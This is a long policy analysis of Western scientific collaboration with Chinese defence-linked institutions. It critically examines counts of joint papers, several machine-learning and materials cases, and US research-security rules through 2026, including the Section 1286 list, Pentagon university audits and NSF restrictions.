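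The strongest argument for holding back general methods may be that they help users much weaker than China. Swissinfo reports that the United States warned partners in the Middle East that the Islamic State group could put PX4 in its drones. Such a group has few researchers and could not easily write its own autopilot, so free software helps it a great deal. It can also buy a ready-made PX4 module for about €100. To keep such modules from the group, governments would have to control a product that civilian drone makers use worldwide, and the original code has been public for more than a decade.

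## What do Chinese defence institutions gain from Western collaborators?

Because anyone can download a published method, the case against joint research depends on what collaborators contribute in person, including training for students. Little of this is publicly recorded, but authorship is, so the debate over Western help for the PLA relies heavily on lists of joint papers. Several organisations have published large totals of these papers.

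### Who counted what

The House Select Committee on the CCP tied just over 700 Pentagon-backed papers to China's defence research and industrial base, which it defined broadly. Its definition covers the PLA, the Seven Sons, state arms makers, official defence laboratories and the security services, as well as every university that SASTIND, the agency overseeing China's defence industry, helps to run. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) identifies at least 58 such universities. They include large general universities such as Sun Yat-sen, so a paper by a mathematician there can count the same as one by an engineer at a missile institute.

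Stoff and colleagues wrote their study for the Center for Research Security & Integrity, an American non-profit that advises governments and universities on such risks. They looked only for laboratories that the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories. They started with more than 200 candidates, searched a publication database, and found 45 that had published with American institutions.

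Strider published two more counts in 2025, *From Innovation to Weaponization* on the United States and *From Innovation to Weaponisation* on Britain. The company sells intelligence on foreign threats to research and technology, so it has a commercial interest in the risk looking large.

*Shared Labs, Shared Harm* (December 2025), a report by the business-intelligence firm Strategy Risks, examines two state-backed AI laboratories, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). The firm chose them mainly for their links to surveillance. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, paid for the work and gives the report's figures in its summary, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025).

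| Who counted | Which Chinese institutions | Fields and years | Total | How much was machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the CCP | PLA, arms makers, security services, defence laboratories, Seven Sons and other universities with a defence-agency link | All fields, June 2023 to June 2025 | Over 700 papers crediting the Pentagon | Not counted; cases include robot swarms and distributed learning |
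| Strider, United States | More than 50 PLA institutes, state arms makers and the Seven Sons | Science, engineering and medicine, 2017 to March 2025 | More than 100,000 pairs of co-authors | Not counted; AI is among the topics |
| Strider, Britain | The same groups, plus at least one other university | The same fields, 2020 to August 2025 | Over 8,000 papers | Not counted; AI is among the topics |
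| Stoff and colleagues | 45 designated defence laboratories | Science and engineering, January 2019 to July 2025 | 1,793 papers, 313 of them crediting US federal money | Not counted; one detailed case |
| Strategy Risks, for the Human Rights Foundation | Two state-backed AI laboratories | All their work with overseas researchers since 2020 | Roughly 3,000 papers | Not counted; includes optics and medical imaging |

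Nobody can work out the machine learning share from these totals. It may be small in the narrowest count, by Stoff and colleagues, because three metals laboratories and one computational physics laboratory wrote 37 per cent of the papers.

The biggest number in the table is the easiest to misread because it counts pairs of authors rather than papers. If a paper has m American authors and n authors from PLA-linked institutes, Strider counts m × n "instances" of collaboration, so a single paper by three Americans and four people from Harbin makes 12 instances. The ten Chinese institutes at the top of the company's list account for almost 96,000 instances but at most about 21,700 papers. About 1,160 of those papers came from a PLA hospital and a PLA medical university. Strider says the measure captures how intense a collaboration is, which makes it reasonable for comparing institutions but a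 poor guide to how much research they share.

Some of the US report's topic labels may also be wrong. The report lists directed energy, a field that includes laser and microwave weapons, and names a Chinese laboratory for processing light alloys among the partners. An alloy laboratory is more likely to work on directed energy *deposition*, a way of 3D-printing metal with a laser, which the British report lists instead. The company used software to match papers, with some human checking. If the software confused the two subjects, which is only a guess, the US report presents some 3D printing as weapons research.

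Stoff and colleagues also found that the American grants credited in the 313 papers were worth at least $943.5 million, most of it from the National Science Foundation, which mainly funds civilian research. That is about $3 million per paper, far more than a typical paper costs, because they counted the whole value of each grant. A five-year grant that produced thirty papers counts in full even if only one had a Chinese co-author. They call the total an underestimate because some grants lacked public figures, but it is still likely to be far above the amount spent on the joint work.

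Two of the five counts are not independent of each other. The House Select Committee on the CCP thanks both Stoff and Eads for data and software, and it used the same publications database they later used for their own study. All the organisations except the committee rely on clients, donors or both for income, and all of them want less collaboration or closer checks on it.

### What a shared byline proves

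A joint paper shows that its co-authors had some contact, but sometimes very little. Strider acknowledges in its notes on method that co-authors may never have met and may have written separate sections that a lead author combined. It therefore excluded papers with 20 or more authors. Stoff and colleagues, who excluded papers with more than 15, call publication data "admittedly a crude measure" and say they usually could not tell whether a paper came from a formal agreement or whether the Chinese side had contributed money or staff.

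Western researchers can also find it hard to tell who their partner is. Stoff and colleagues found English names containing the word "defence" for only two of the 45 laboratories, although many use the word in Chinese. They think the laboratories leave it out deliberately. An American professor who looked up a partner in English could easily have missed the connection to defence, but asking a Chinese-speaking colleague or, after 2019, checking the Australian tracker of defence universities would often have revealed it.

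Even the narrowest definition requires judgement. Central South University's State Key Laboratory of Powder Metallurgy supplied 285 of the 1,793 papers, more than any other laboratory. Stoff and colleagues acknowledge that no current authoritative source calls it a "national defence" laboratory, and count it because of its record of work for the PLA. Defence laboratories will become harder to identify because China is merging its civilian and defence laboratories into one national system, as the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, reported in 2022.

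A university's high total can also reflect a few relationships rather than a widespread practice. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, has the most papers, with 88. One materials scientist there co-wrote 54 papers with Chinese defence laboratories, and 42 of those involved the powder metallurgy laboratory and had American federal funding. Those 42 papers make up 13 per cent of all the federally funded papers in the study.

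### A paper on target tracking

One case that Stoff and colleagues describe is a machine learning paper, *Long Short-term Memory-based Deep Recurrent Neural Networks for Target Tracking*. Pramod Varshney of Syracuse University in New York State wrote it with researchers at Xidian University in Xi'an, one of China's main schools of military electronics.

Tracking means estimating where a moving object is, and where it is going, from readings that are always slightly wrong. A conventional tracker predicts the object's next position and then corrects the prediction when a new reading arrives. In its simplest form the correction is

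new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

where K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to trust the reading. The prediction comes from an assumed rule, such as flight in a straight line at a steady speed. If the aircraft turns hard, the rule is wrong and the tracker may lose it. A long short-term memory network can learn from many example tracks instead. It takes in the readings one at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before, so it can learn what the start of a turn looks like.

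The American money came from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, through an $800,000 grant in a programme on systems that adapt to incoming data. The paper's acknowledgements also list three Chinese sources, one of them the 111 Project, which brings foreign experts to Chinese universities. Varshney has held an honorary guest professorship at Xidian, and Stoff and colleagues think it is probably connected to that project. They found the funding in the acknowledgements, and they do not claim that any American institution in their study broke the law.

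The Chinese authors belong to Xidian's National Key Laboratory of Radar Signal Processing. Some Chinese sources still use its older Chinese name, which identifies it as a national defence laboratory. A 2011 photograph on the laboratory's website shows a sign that includes the words "national defence" in Chinese but omits them from the English underneath.

Stoff and colleagues list possible uses for the method, including surveillance, missile tracking and fire control, but they do not connect it to any later contract, product or radar in China, or to anything the US Air Force uses. The Xidian group has probably cited the paper since, because scientists cite their own work. Those citations would technically count as uptake by a military-linked body, but we would learn almost nothing from them about whether the PLA tracks aircraft this way.

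Xidian's engineers could also have built such a tracker by themselves. The computer scientists Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the underlying type of network in 1997, and anyone can use it. If Varshney gave the engineers something they could not have read, it was probably judgement about which approaches are worth trying, drawn from research that, according to his university profile, the Pentagon has funded for more than four decades. That judgement could be valuable to a radar laboratory, but a list of authors can't show whether he shared it.

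### Claims of later military use

The people who compile these cases sometimes describe possible uses as if they had happened. Another paper written with the same Xidian laboratory credits a $270,000 National Science Foundation grant for making car radars work better alongside one another. Stoff and colleagues conclude that the American research "is being used to enhance PRC military radar capabilities". They base this on a Chinese grant, also credited in the paper, for designing radar signals under deception jamming, in which false signals mislead a radar. The Chinese grant is good evidence of what the Chinese partners wanted to study, but it does not show that the car-radar work improved any military radar.

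Claims about surveillance also vary in strength. The Human Rights Foundation writes that the collaborations with Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI "risk enabling" human rights abuses. Fox News quoted Strategy Risks making the much stronger claim that they "facilitated" such abuses. The laboratories' own ties to surveillance are better documented. SAIRI's director since 2020 came from CETC, the state electronics conglomerate that built a policing system used in the mass detention of people in Xinjiang.

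The link to American military money is comparatively weak. The Human Rights Foundation lists 17 acknowledgements of American agencies in SAIRI's papers, only one of them to the Navy's research office. It also lists a 2022 optics paper with MIT that DARPA partly funded. Its main machine learning example for Zhejiang Lab is research with Carnegie Mellon on tracking several moving objects at once, supported by the Navy and the National Science Foundation. The Human Rights Foundation connects this work to the monitoring of protests. Self-driving cars need the same ability to avoid pedestrians, so the choice of partner is more troubling than the subject.

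Britain's University of Bath listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner in CAMERA 2.0, a $13 million publicly funded programme. The Human Rights Foundation says the programme focused on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk and can work even when their faces are hidden. Bath's centre also studies human movement for films, sport and rehabilitation. A formal partnership is better evidence of contact than co-authoring a paper, but the foundation does not say what Zhejiang Lab received from it.

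The strongest evidence of later military use comes from outside machine learning. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body, about a 12-year partnership with an American professor whose work the Pentagon had funded. The document credits the partnership with helping China develop "new materials and technologies for cutting-edge defense weapons and equipment". If genuine, it is the recipient's own account of using the help, which a list of co-authors cannot provide. Officials may exaggerate when they praise a foreign partner, but they had less reason than an American critic to describe ordinary materials science as weapons work.

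The committee is less sure about its other two leading cases, on hypersonic flight and high-energy forms of nitrogen. In a summary heading, it writes that American research "advanced" Chinese strategic weapons, but in the heading above the cases it writes "likely advanced". Chinese news reports support the nitrogen case. For hypersonics, the committee relies mainly on a joint laboratory between a Duke University professor and Northwestern Polytechnical University, and on the Chinese partners' other defence projects.

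The committee offers no comparable evidence in its machine learning cases. One is a 2025 paper on sequential decision-making by researchers in Texas and Arizona with partners at Beihang and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. The US Navy funded it through a grant for planning missions for swarms of autonomous systems that can withstand attack. The committee lists ways the mathematics could help drones and electronic warfare, but does not identify anyone in China who has used it for either purpose.

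### Researchers who move

The Chinese government has long tried to bring scientists home or, failing that, to benefit from their work abroad. In one directive, five ministries encourage Chinese scholars overseas to take part-time or honorary posts in China, carry out joint research, and use foreign laboratories to help develop technology at home. According to a 2018 analysis cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP, 18,000 people had taken part in more than 7,000 projects under a related plan. This is good evidence of what officials want, but it doesn't show what any particular scientist agreed to do.

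Some researchers return from the West directly to defence laboratories. Stoff and colleagues describe two chemists who spent six or seven years at the University of Idaho with a group that developed explosives and germ-killing compounds with Pentagon funding. Both then joined Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, through schemes for recruiting talent from overseas. One has since worked on a project with part of its title replaced by "XXX", which in China often marks secret or military research. People learn to make new explosives by practising under supervision, so the two chemists probably took home skills that can't be learned from the group's papers.

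Machine learning depends less on laboratory practice than some fields do, because so much of it is in public code, but experience still helps. People who have trained large models learn to recognise a failing run early, which can save weeks of expensive computing. Nobody has published a good count of how many machine learning researchers bring such experience to the PLA or its suppliers.

According to Strider, about 40 per cent of Northwestern Polytechnical University's graduates take jobs in the defence sector, compared with 30 per cent at Harbin Institute of Technology and 15 per cent at Nanjing University of Science and Technology. These figures cover graduates in every subject and are a rough guide to where students with defence-university ties end up. A Western professor who takes a visiting doctoral student from one of the Seven Sons can't know whether that student will work in defence.

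Many returning scientists go to civilian institutions. Guo-Jun Qi, an AI researcher, took a post at Westlake University in Hangzhou after a decade in the United States. Qi said he was drawn by its "free-spirited atmosphere", Ling reports in *AI expert Guo-Jun Qi leaves US for China*. Congress has paid far more attention to Song-Chun Zhu's move.

Zhu studied computer science in Hefei in the 1980s. He recalled in VnExpress' *'I have to do it'* that he and his fellow students saw America as "a beacon, a cathedral of science". A book by the British neuroscientist David Marr, who treated human sight as a mathematical process, drew him to computer vision. He went to Harvard in 1992 for a doctorate and later led a large AI research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In September 2020 he left for Beijing, according to The Washington Times (2024). He has since directed the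 Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and led an AI institute attached to two of the city's universities.

Lawmakers were concerned about the public money. Tatlow (2023) reported in a Newsweek investigation, *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, that projects led by Zhu had won at least $30 million in federal grants. Zhu had joined a Chinese talent programme in 2010, according to the science policy reporter McKenzie. Newsweek also reported that, while American funding continued, he set up a parallel institute near Wuhan and took a position at a Beijing university that Newsweek described as mainly supporting military research. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party highlighted two Office of Naval Research grants, together worth $1.2 million, awarded in 2021 to a project Zhu had once led. In January 2024 that committee and the House Energy and Commerce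 Committee asked UCLA, the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon for documents. Tatlow adds that Zhu has compared the military importance of advanced AI to that of the atomic bomb.

Zhu said in The Guardian's *'I have to do it'* (2025) that he decided to leave in the summer of 2020 because he was disillusioned with the direction of AI research and with American politics, including campus progressivism and the national-security campaigns of the Trump years. He also had a family reason, as China had recruited his younger daughter, a figure skater, in 2018 to compete at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing.

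Both accounts could be true. Zhu's posts tied him to Chinese institutions for a decade before he moved, and American agencies kept funding his projects during that time. Lawmakers can reasonably ask what the agencies knew, particularly about the 2021 money. The answer might be mundane, because a university can keep a grant running under another professor after its original leader leaves. Neither the grants nor the Beijing posts show that Zhu broke a rule, misused a grant or gave anything to the PLA. The presidential memorandum that told federal agencies to make researchers disclose their participation in foreign talent programmes dates from January 2021, after he had left.

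On the evidence so far, Zhu's move is a loss of talent to a rival country. Whether China's armed forces also gain depends on what his institutes do for them. Rules on joint papers would not have stopped him from taking with him the understanding of the field he had built up over nearly three decades in America, much of it at public expense.

### What the Western partners get

Western scientists also gain from these partnerships, including in cases that critics cite. Researchers from MIT and Peking University collaborated on a 2024 paper on hydrogen production, which the US Army's research laboratory helped to fund. They ran calculations on two Chinese supercomputers built by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The House Select Committee on the CCP treats this as exposure of American research to a military institution, but it also gave a project funded by American taxpayers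 free computing time. Exchanges that grew out of the University of Tennessee's partnership brought students to America, but they also sent more than 30 US-based materials scientists to work at Central South University.

*AI entanglements*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, sets out Europe's case for collaborating with China. AI research relies on open-source projects with contributors in many countries, and collaboration gives European work more impact. European firms with laboratories in China can also learn about new technology there. MERICS adds that Britain is second only to the United States in the number of papers with Chinese co-authors, so British universities would have much to lose from a general break. But these benefits come from collaboration with China as a whole. They are a weaker argument for working with a radar laboratory than with a hospital, and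 a European scientist could keep most of them while avoiding the 45 defence laboratories.

Publication also limits what either side gains exclusively. Once the Syracuse and Xidian researchers had published their paper, engineers in California and Moscow could read it too. The Chinese co-authors had a head start of perhaps a year and could ask Varshney questions. A head start on a method built from public parts is probably worth little to a military that takes many years to bring in a new radar. Being able to ask questions might be worth more, especially to a laboratory that is weak in the subject, but Chinese groups are now among the strongest in computer vision and signal processing. In materials, explosives and engines, results depend on equipment and practical skill, so a partner can still supply a great deal that a paper leaves out. That may be why the best-documented gains come from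 those fields, although better alloys are also easier to notice than better software.

The Quincy Institute argues for "smart openness", meaning precise safeguards around sensitive dual-use technology and few barriers elsewhere, because the United States will see less of what others are discovering if it closes off its own science. Few people on either side would object to this principle, but the tracking paper shows how hard it is to apply. Its method was public and its topic was useful to air traffic controllers, but its Chinese authors worked in a defence laboratory. A rule restricting certain partners would have stopped the paper, though it would probably have been allowed under a rule restricting certain subjects.

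## What do American research-security rules forbid, and what have they changed?

American research-security rules mostly restrict whom professors can work with rather than what they can study. Federal agencies attach these rules to their grants, so the rules apply to professors who want federal funding.

### Declaring foreign ties

In January 2021 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). It required agencies to make researchers declare their affiliations, their other research funding and any part they play in foreign talent programmes, when they apply for funding and during the award. *Research Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the five agencies that fund the most outside research apply these rules. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, check researchers' declarations against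 public and commercial data.

A researcher usually faces milder consequences for declaring a risky tie than for hiding it. The agency can still fund a project with a declared tie on conditions, and might ask the university to replace someone with large financial interests in Chinese companies. If the researcher hides the tie, the agency can end the grant, bar the person from future awards or call in investigators. The Justice Department prosecuted some researchers over undisclosed ties under its China Initiative.

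The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has published the fullest count of suspected cases, with 657 allegations of improper foreign influence by November 2024, 570 of them involving China. These are accusations, and concealing a Chinese grant does not mean that the PLA learned anything. The GAO also found that none of the five agencies had assessed whether its safeguards prevent discrimination by race or national origin. The Pentagon did not comment on the GAO's recommendation that it do so.

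### Foreign talent programmes

Some ties disqualify a researcher even if the researcher declares them. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Pentagon can't fund a project if a key researcher on it takes part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program".

A programme meets the legal definition of malign only if its sponsor is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or appears on a Pentagon list, and it rewards the scientist for accepting at least one of nine conditions. These include handing over unpublished data without permission, recruiting other researchers, and keeping the arrangement secret from an employer. Rewards include money, honorary titles and free travel. An honorary professorship in Xi'an is therefore not malign in itself, but one that obliges the holder to recruit students might be, and an agency may have to see the contract to tell the difference.

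The Pentagon names six programmes it considers a threat, including China's Thousand Talents Plan and Russia's Project 5-100. It must verify every year that nobody listed in a project's progress report belongs to a malign programme.

### The Pentagon's risk review

Agencies review proposals for security risks before selecting them for awards, according to the University of Rochester's *Federal Agency Risk Reviews of Fundamental Research Projects*. The Pentagon's reviewers follow a *Decision Matrix* (2026) that sorts a researcher's foreign ties into those that rule out funding, those that require "mitigation" and those that need no action. Mitigation means any step that reduces the risk, and officials decide case by case what to ask for.

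| What reviewers check | Rules out funding | Requires mitigation if it happened in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | A key researcher belongs to a malign programme | A key researcher took part in one, or wrote papers with someone who does |
| Foreign money | Nothing | Funding from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Nothing | Filing a US-funded invention in one of those countries first, or sharing a patent with someone at a listed body |
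| Listed bodies | Doing the research with a listed body or its staff, or passing money to them | An appointment at a listed body, or papers written with its staff |

None of the four checks concerns the subject of the research. Reviewers would treat a Chinese co-author the same way on a project about drone swarms as on one about soil.

The 2026 version uses 13 government lists of restricted bodies, up from four in 2025, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. One is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods and technology. But reviewers now look back five years instead of ten.

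Under today's rules, the Air Force could not fund a proposal for the target-tracking paper that included researchers from Xidian University, which is on one of the lists. If the American professor applied alone but had published with Xidian researchers in the past five years, or held an honorary post at Xidian, the Air Force would have to ask for mitigation. The ban also covers equipment from listed bodies, so it would probably have ruled out the Army-backed hydrogen study, which used supercomputers built by the National University of Defense Technology.

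The matrix defines a forbidden collaboration as one "identified in the fundamental research project proposal". Read literally, this definition leaves out partnerships that begin after the award, which the Pentagon would have to find later.

The treatment of co-authors causes the most trouble. Under the matrix, officials are not to reject a proposal over co-authorship alone. But the Pentagon warns researchers in the introduction to its list of problem institutions that working with a person from one of them "may negatively impact their eligibility for federal funding". A cautious professor will probably act on the warning. Hogan Lovells calls the focus on co-authors "a real challenge" because papers now have so many authors, some of whom contributed very little. Caltech's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation for Fundamental Research* (2026) describes how staff there go through a researcher's earlier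 publications and patents to help the researcher write a mitigation plan.

### The Section 1286 list

Most of the 13 lists exist for other purposes, such as trade controls or financial sanctions. The Pentagon compiles one specifically for research, under section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019. This list names foreign institutions that the Pentagon says raise the risk that US-funded research will be misused.

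The list began as a warning, and Congress gradually gave it legal force. According to AAU, the 2024 defence act required the Pentagon to notify people it suspected of knowingly dealing with listed organisations and to let them appeal. The act also added a yearly certification. The 2025 act banned Pentagon funding for fundamental research done with listed organisations, starting in fiscal year 2026.

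The Pentagon published the current version of its Section 1286 list, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, on 23 July 2026. It names 130 institutions. Of these, 88 are in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026), and the rest are in Russia and Iran. Many are military academies, but others are large general universities, including the newly added Fudan, Shandong and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Some academics were less surprised by these three additions than they might have been a few years ago.

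The list matches known PLA suppliers fairly well at the top and poorly further down. All of the Seven Sons are on it, and so is Shanghai Jiao Tong. The only Tsinghua entry is the Center for International Security and Strategy. East China Normal, Nankai, Beijing Jiaotong and Beijing University of Technology, which also sell to the PLA, are missing, though any of them could be on one of the other 12 lists. Central South University is listed only for its lightweight structural materials laboratory, not for its powder metallurgy laboratory, which came first in Stoff and colleagues' count.

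The Pentagon may have left these gaps deliberately, because it thinks a university that won three small contracts is not worth listing or because it has information that outsiders lack. It publishes no reasons for individual entries, so outsiders can't judge whether the gaps are mistakes.

A university compliance office also has to match names, and errors and ambiguities in the list make this harder. The list misspells Hangzhou Dianzi and Xi'an Jiaotong universities. In place of the Chinese name of the Air Force Command College, it prints the Chinese for "institution code", presumably copied from a directory. It names the Chinese Academy of Sciences "and select affiliates", followed by ten institutes. The academy's Institute of Automation, which sold audio-processing algorithms to the PLA, is not one of the ten, so an applicant could reasonably be unsure whether the list covers it.

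### Student visas

The risk review excludes students from its definition of an affiliation. The government restricts their entry to the country instead. In May 2020 President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have studied at, worked at or received money from an institution that supports military-civil fusion. Undergraduates are exempt, as are people in fields that officials consider irrelevant to the policy. President Biden kept it in force.

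The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020. Researchers at CSET estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. They had to guess which universities it covered, because the government did not publish its criteria or a list of institutions. An American professor can therefore admit a doctoral student in computer vision and learn only months later that a consular officer has refused the visa.

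The proclamation addresses the skills that students take home, which the other rules miss. But if Strider's figures are right, most graduates of Northwestern Polytechnical University and Harbin Institute of Technology do not go into defence jobs, and the proclamation treats them like the ones who do. It also turns away people who might have stayed and worked in American laboratories.

### The SAFE Research Act

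In 2025 Moolenaar proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have barred every federal agency from giving grants to researchers with "affiliations" to "hostile foreign entities". The House of Representatives included it in its version of the 2026 defence act.

AAU and APLU asked the armed services committees that October to remove it. They complained that the House had never properly debated the bill. They also argued that its definitions would cover any agreement with any university in China in the five years before a funding application, including agreements for language courses and study abroad. A professor could lose funding for working with a former student who had gone home because an American visa required it. The bill would also have made researchers report gifts of any value.

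The associations represent universities that depend partly on federal grants, and they were describing the broadest reading of the text. But their objection to the five-year rule is strong on any reading. Researchers can't undo a paper they published in 2021, when no law discouraged it, so punishing them for it would not stop any transfer. The committee could answer that the existing rules had failed to prevent the roughly 700 Pentagon-backed papers it had tied to China's defence research base. Many of those papers, though, probably came from grants that predated the Pentagon's 2023 policy on risk reviews, so they are poor evidence about the current rules.

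The negotiators dropped the bill in December 2025. They also dropped two other proposals, according to McKenzie (2025), *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*. A Senate proposal would have stopped universities with Pentagon research money from signing contracts with certain countries and foreign bodies, and a House proposal would have barred leaders of defence projects from working with such bodies for three years.

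Section 215 survived, and it extends the 2025 funding ban by a year. It forbids the Pentagon to spend money authorised for 2026 on fundamental research that a university does with a body on the Section 1286 list. An assistant secretary can waive the ban for an individual grant in the interests of national security. Section 215 is much narrower than the SAFE Research Act because it covers only research that the Pentagon pays for, and leaves a professor's other work to the risk review.

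### The Pentagon acts on its own

Within a month, and without a new law, the Pentagon adopted versions of some of the policies the committee had recommended in its 2025 report. In early January 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, signed a memorandum that barred fundamental research funding for companies on another Pentagon list, of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The Pentagon's announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, also promised a shared database of risk reviews and automated vetting of researchers. *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, reports that officials must now check every award with mitigation measures once a year, along with at least 25 per cent of the others. The longer set of lists in the risk review followed in March.

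When it published the July list, the Pentagon advised "strict caution" about collaboration, funding or data-sharing with any institution on it. On 17 August it ordered 30 American universities to audit their academic, financial and research ties to bodies on the list, and to organisations associated with rebranded Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-funded centres for language and culture. The universities had to assess whether any sensitive research was exposed, end "problematic partnerships" and report back by 31 August, or risk their eligibility for future federal research funding.

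The order went well beyond section 215, which covers only Pentagon-funded research. Braverman, Schroeder and Tom (2026), in *DoD Orders 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Collaborations*, advised universities to identify the legal authority for the request. Few universities would want to take that question to court with two weeks to reply. Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* notes that losing money from DARPA or the Office of Naval Research could close whole research groups.

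For *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries*, DefenseScoop obtained the institutions' names from an official. They include MIT, Harvard, Johns Hopkins and Berkeley, but also Bryant, Drake and Northeastern State in Oklahoma, which are not known for defence research. The Pentagon did not explain its choice. The smaller universities may have been chosen because of past links to Confucius Institutes, but that is a guess.

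Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She complained that the council had helped create the first version of the list during Trump's first term (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*). She said most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions, and she feared the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed.

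Moolenaar defended the order the next day, saying in a House Select Committee on the CCP statement that universities which "repeatedly fail to follow basic research security guidelines" should face real consequences. That is a reasonable principle, but the Pentagon had not publicly accused any of the 30 of breaking a rule. His better argument is that universities had years of warning about partners with PLA ties. Spreitzer's account supports this as much as it supports her own case. If most universities had already left such partnerships, the audits should have been easy for them, and the rest could hardly claim to be surprised.

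### Eighty of what?

The Pentagon announced the results on 19 October. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026), from the news site Newsroom America, reports the Pentagon's claim that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the ties they identified to bodies on the July list. The audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", some of them precautionary and involving bodies not on the list. Officials praised seven universities, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, for doing more than the minimum.

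Others changed the meaning of the number when they repeated it. The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) describes 80 relationships that "have been or will be terminated", so some were apparently still running. The House Select Committee on the CCP described the actions as more than 80 "collaborations" with Chinese bodies, and Moolenaar called dozens of them "dangerous". But the July list includes Russian and Iranian bodies, and the Pentagon gave no breakdown by country. It also did not say whether one partnership could count as several actions, for example if a university cancelled both an exchange agreement and a visiting post.

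Even if each action ended one partnership, the average would be fewer than three per university. A terminated partnership could be a joint radar laboratory or an undergraduate exchange agreement unused since 2018. The total also includes precautionary cancellations, because a university with a lot of federal money at stake has good reason to cancel even a harmless agreement with an unlisted institution.

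### The National Science Foundation and the 2027 defence act

The NSF plans to ban collaboration with bodies on US restricted-party lists in projects it funds, starting in fiscal year 2027. It announced the plan in a letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Previously it had weighed such cases individually. The NSF said it wanted to match the Pentagon's approach, but its plan is stricter about researchers' own ties to listed bodies. The Pentagon asks for mitigation if a researcher holds a post at a listed body, while the NSF would forbid senior researchers on its projects to hold such a post, or to take research money from a listed body, during the award.

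This matters more for machine learning than the size of the Pentagon's basic research budget would suggest, because the NSF funds so much civilian computer science. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, reports that Moolenaar called the plan "commendable and commonsense". China's state-run Science and Technology Daily attacked it. Hu (2026), in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, points out that the government drew up these lists to control exports, military supply chains and telecoms equipment, and that none of them forbids joint research. Hu is right that the NSF would be using the lists for a new purpose, but a funder can decline to pay for research that remains legal. The better criticism is that a body listed because of its telecoms equipment is not necessarily a risky partner in mathematics.

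*Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported on 4 December that the NSF had since dropped some of its most controversial proposals and was now proposing a weaker version of its earlier grantmaking changes. The restrictions had not yet been adopted, and research organisations still objected that they could complicate compliance and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

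Section 215 covers only money authorised for 2026, so Congress has to decide what replaces it. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Moolenaar is also promoting a successor to the SAFE Research Act, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. It would extend the Pentagon's current policy to every federal agency by forbidding them to fund collaborations with bodies on the government's existing restricted lists. Universities could at least look up the names on those lists, whereas the earlier bill relied on broad definitions of hostility and affiliation. Even if Congress let the ban in section 215 lapse, the Pentagon could keep its own, because the risk review imposes it as a matter of policy.

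### What would show that the rules work?

Because of the rules, universities now fill in common forms, search their professors' publications and end agreements when the Pentagon asks. But the rules are meant to stop foreign armed forces from benefiting from American research, and nobody has published a measure of that. The number of agreements ended is a poor substitute, because it could be high if frightened universities are cancelling harmless agreements, or low if researchers have become better at hiding their ties.

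The Pentagon could easily provide some better evidence, because it already has the universities' reports. It could publish, without naming anyone, what the 80 actions involved, including how many of the partnerships were active and how many were in technical subjects. The most useful figure would be the number in which the foreign partner had access to something unpublished, such as code, data or equipment.

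The yearly spot checks could also show how common hidden ties are, provided that officials choose the awards at random. Suppose they check every award with mitigation measures and find *m* undeclared ties, and check a random quarter of the others and find *n*. A fair estimate of the total is then

*m* + 4*n*

If the total fell each year while the checks stayed equally thorough, the disclosure rules would probably be working. The January memorandum sets the 25 per cent minimum, but public accounts of it do not say how officials will choose which awards to check or whether they will publish the results.

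Researchers could use the July list to test whether listing reduces contact. They could count Fudan's papers with American co-authors before and after July 2026, and compare the change with that at a similar university that the Pentagon did not list, such as Zhejiang. They would have to wait two or three years, since papers appear long after the work is done. They should also check whether Fudan's scientists had replaced their American partners with Canadians or Germans, in which case the PLA would have lost little.

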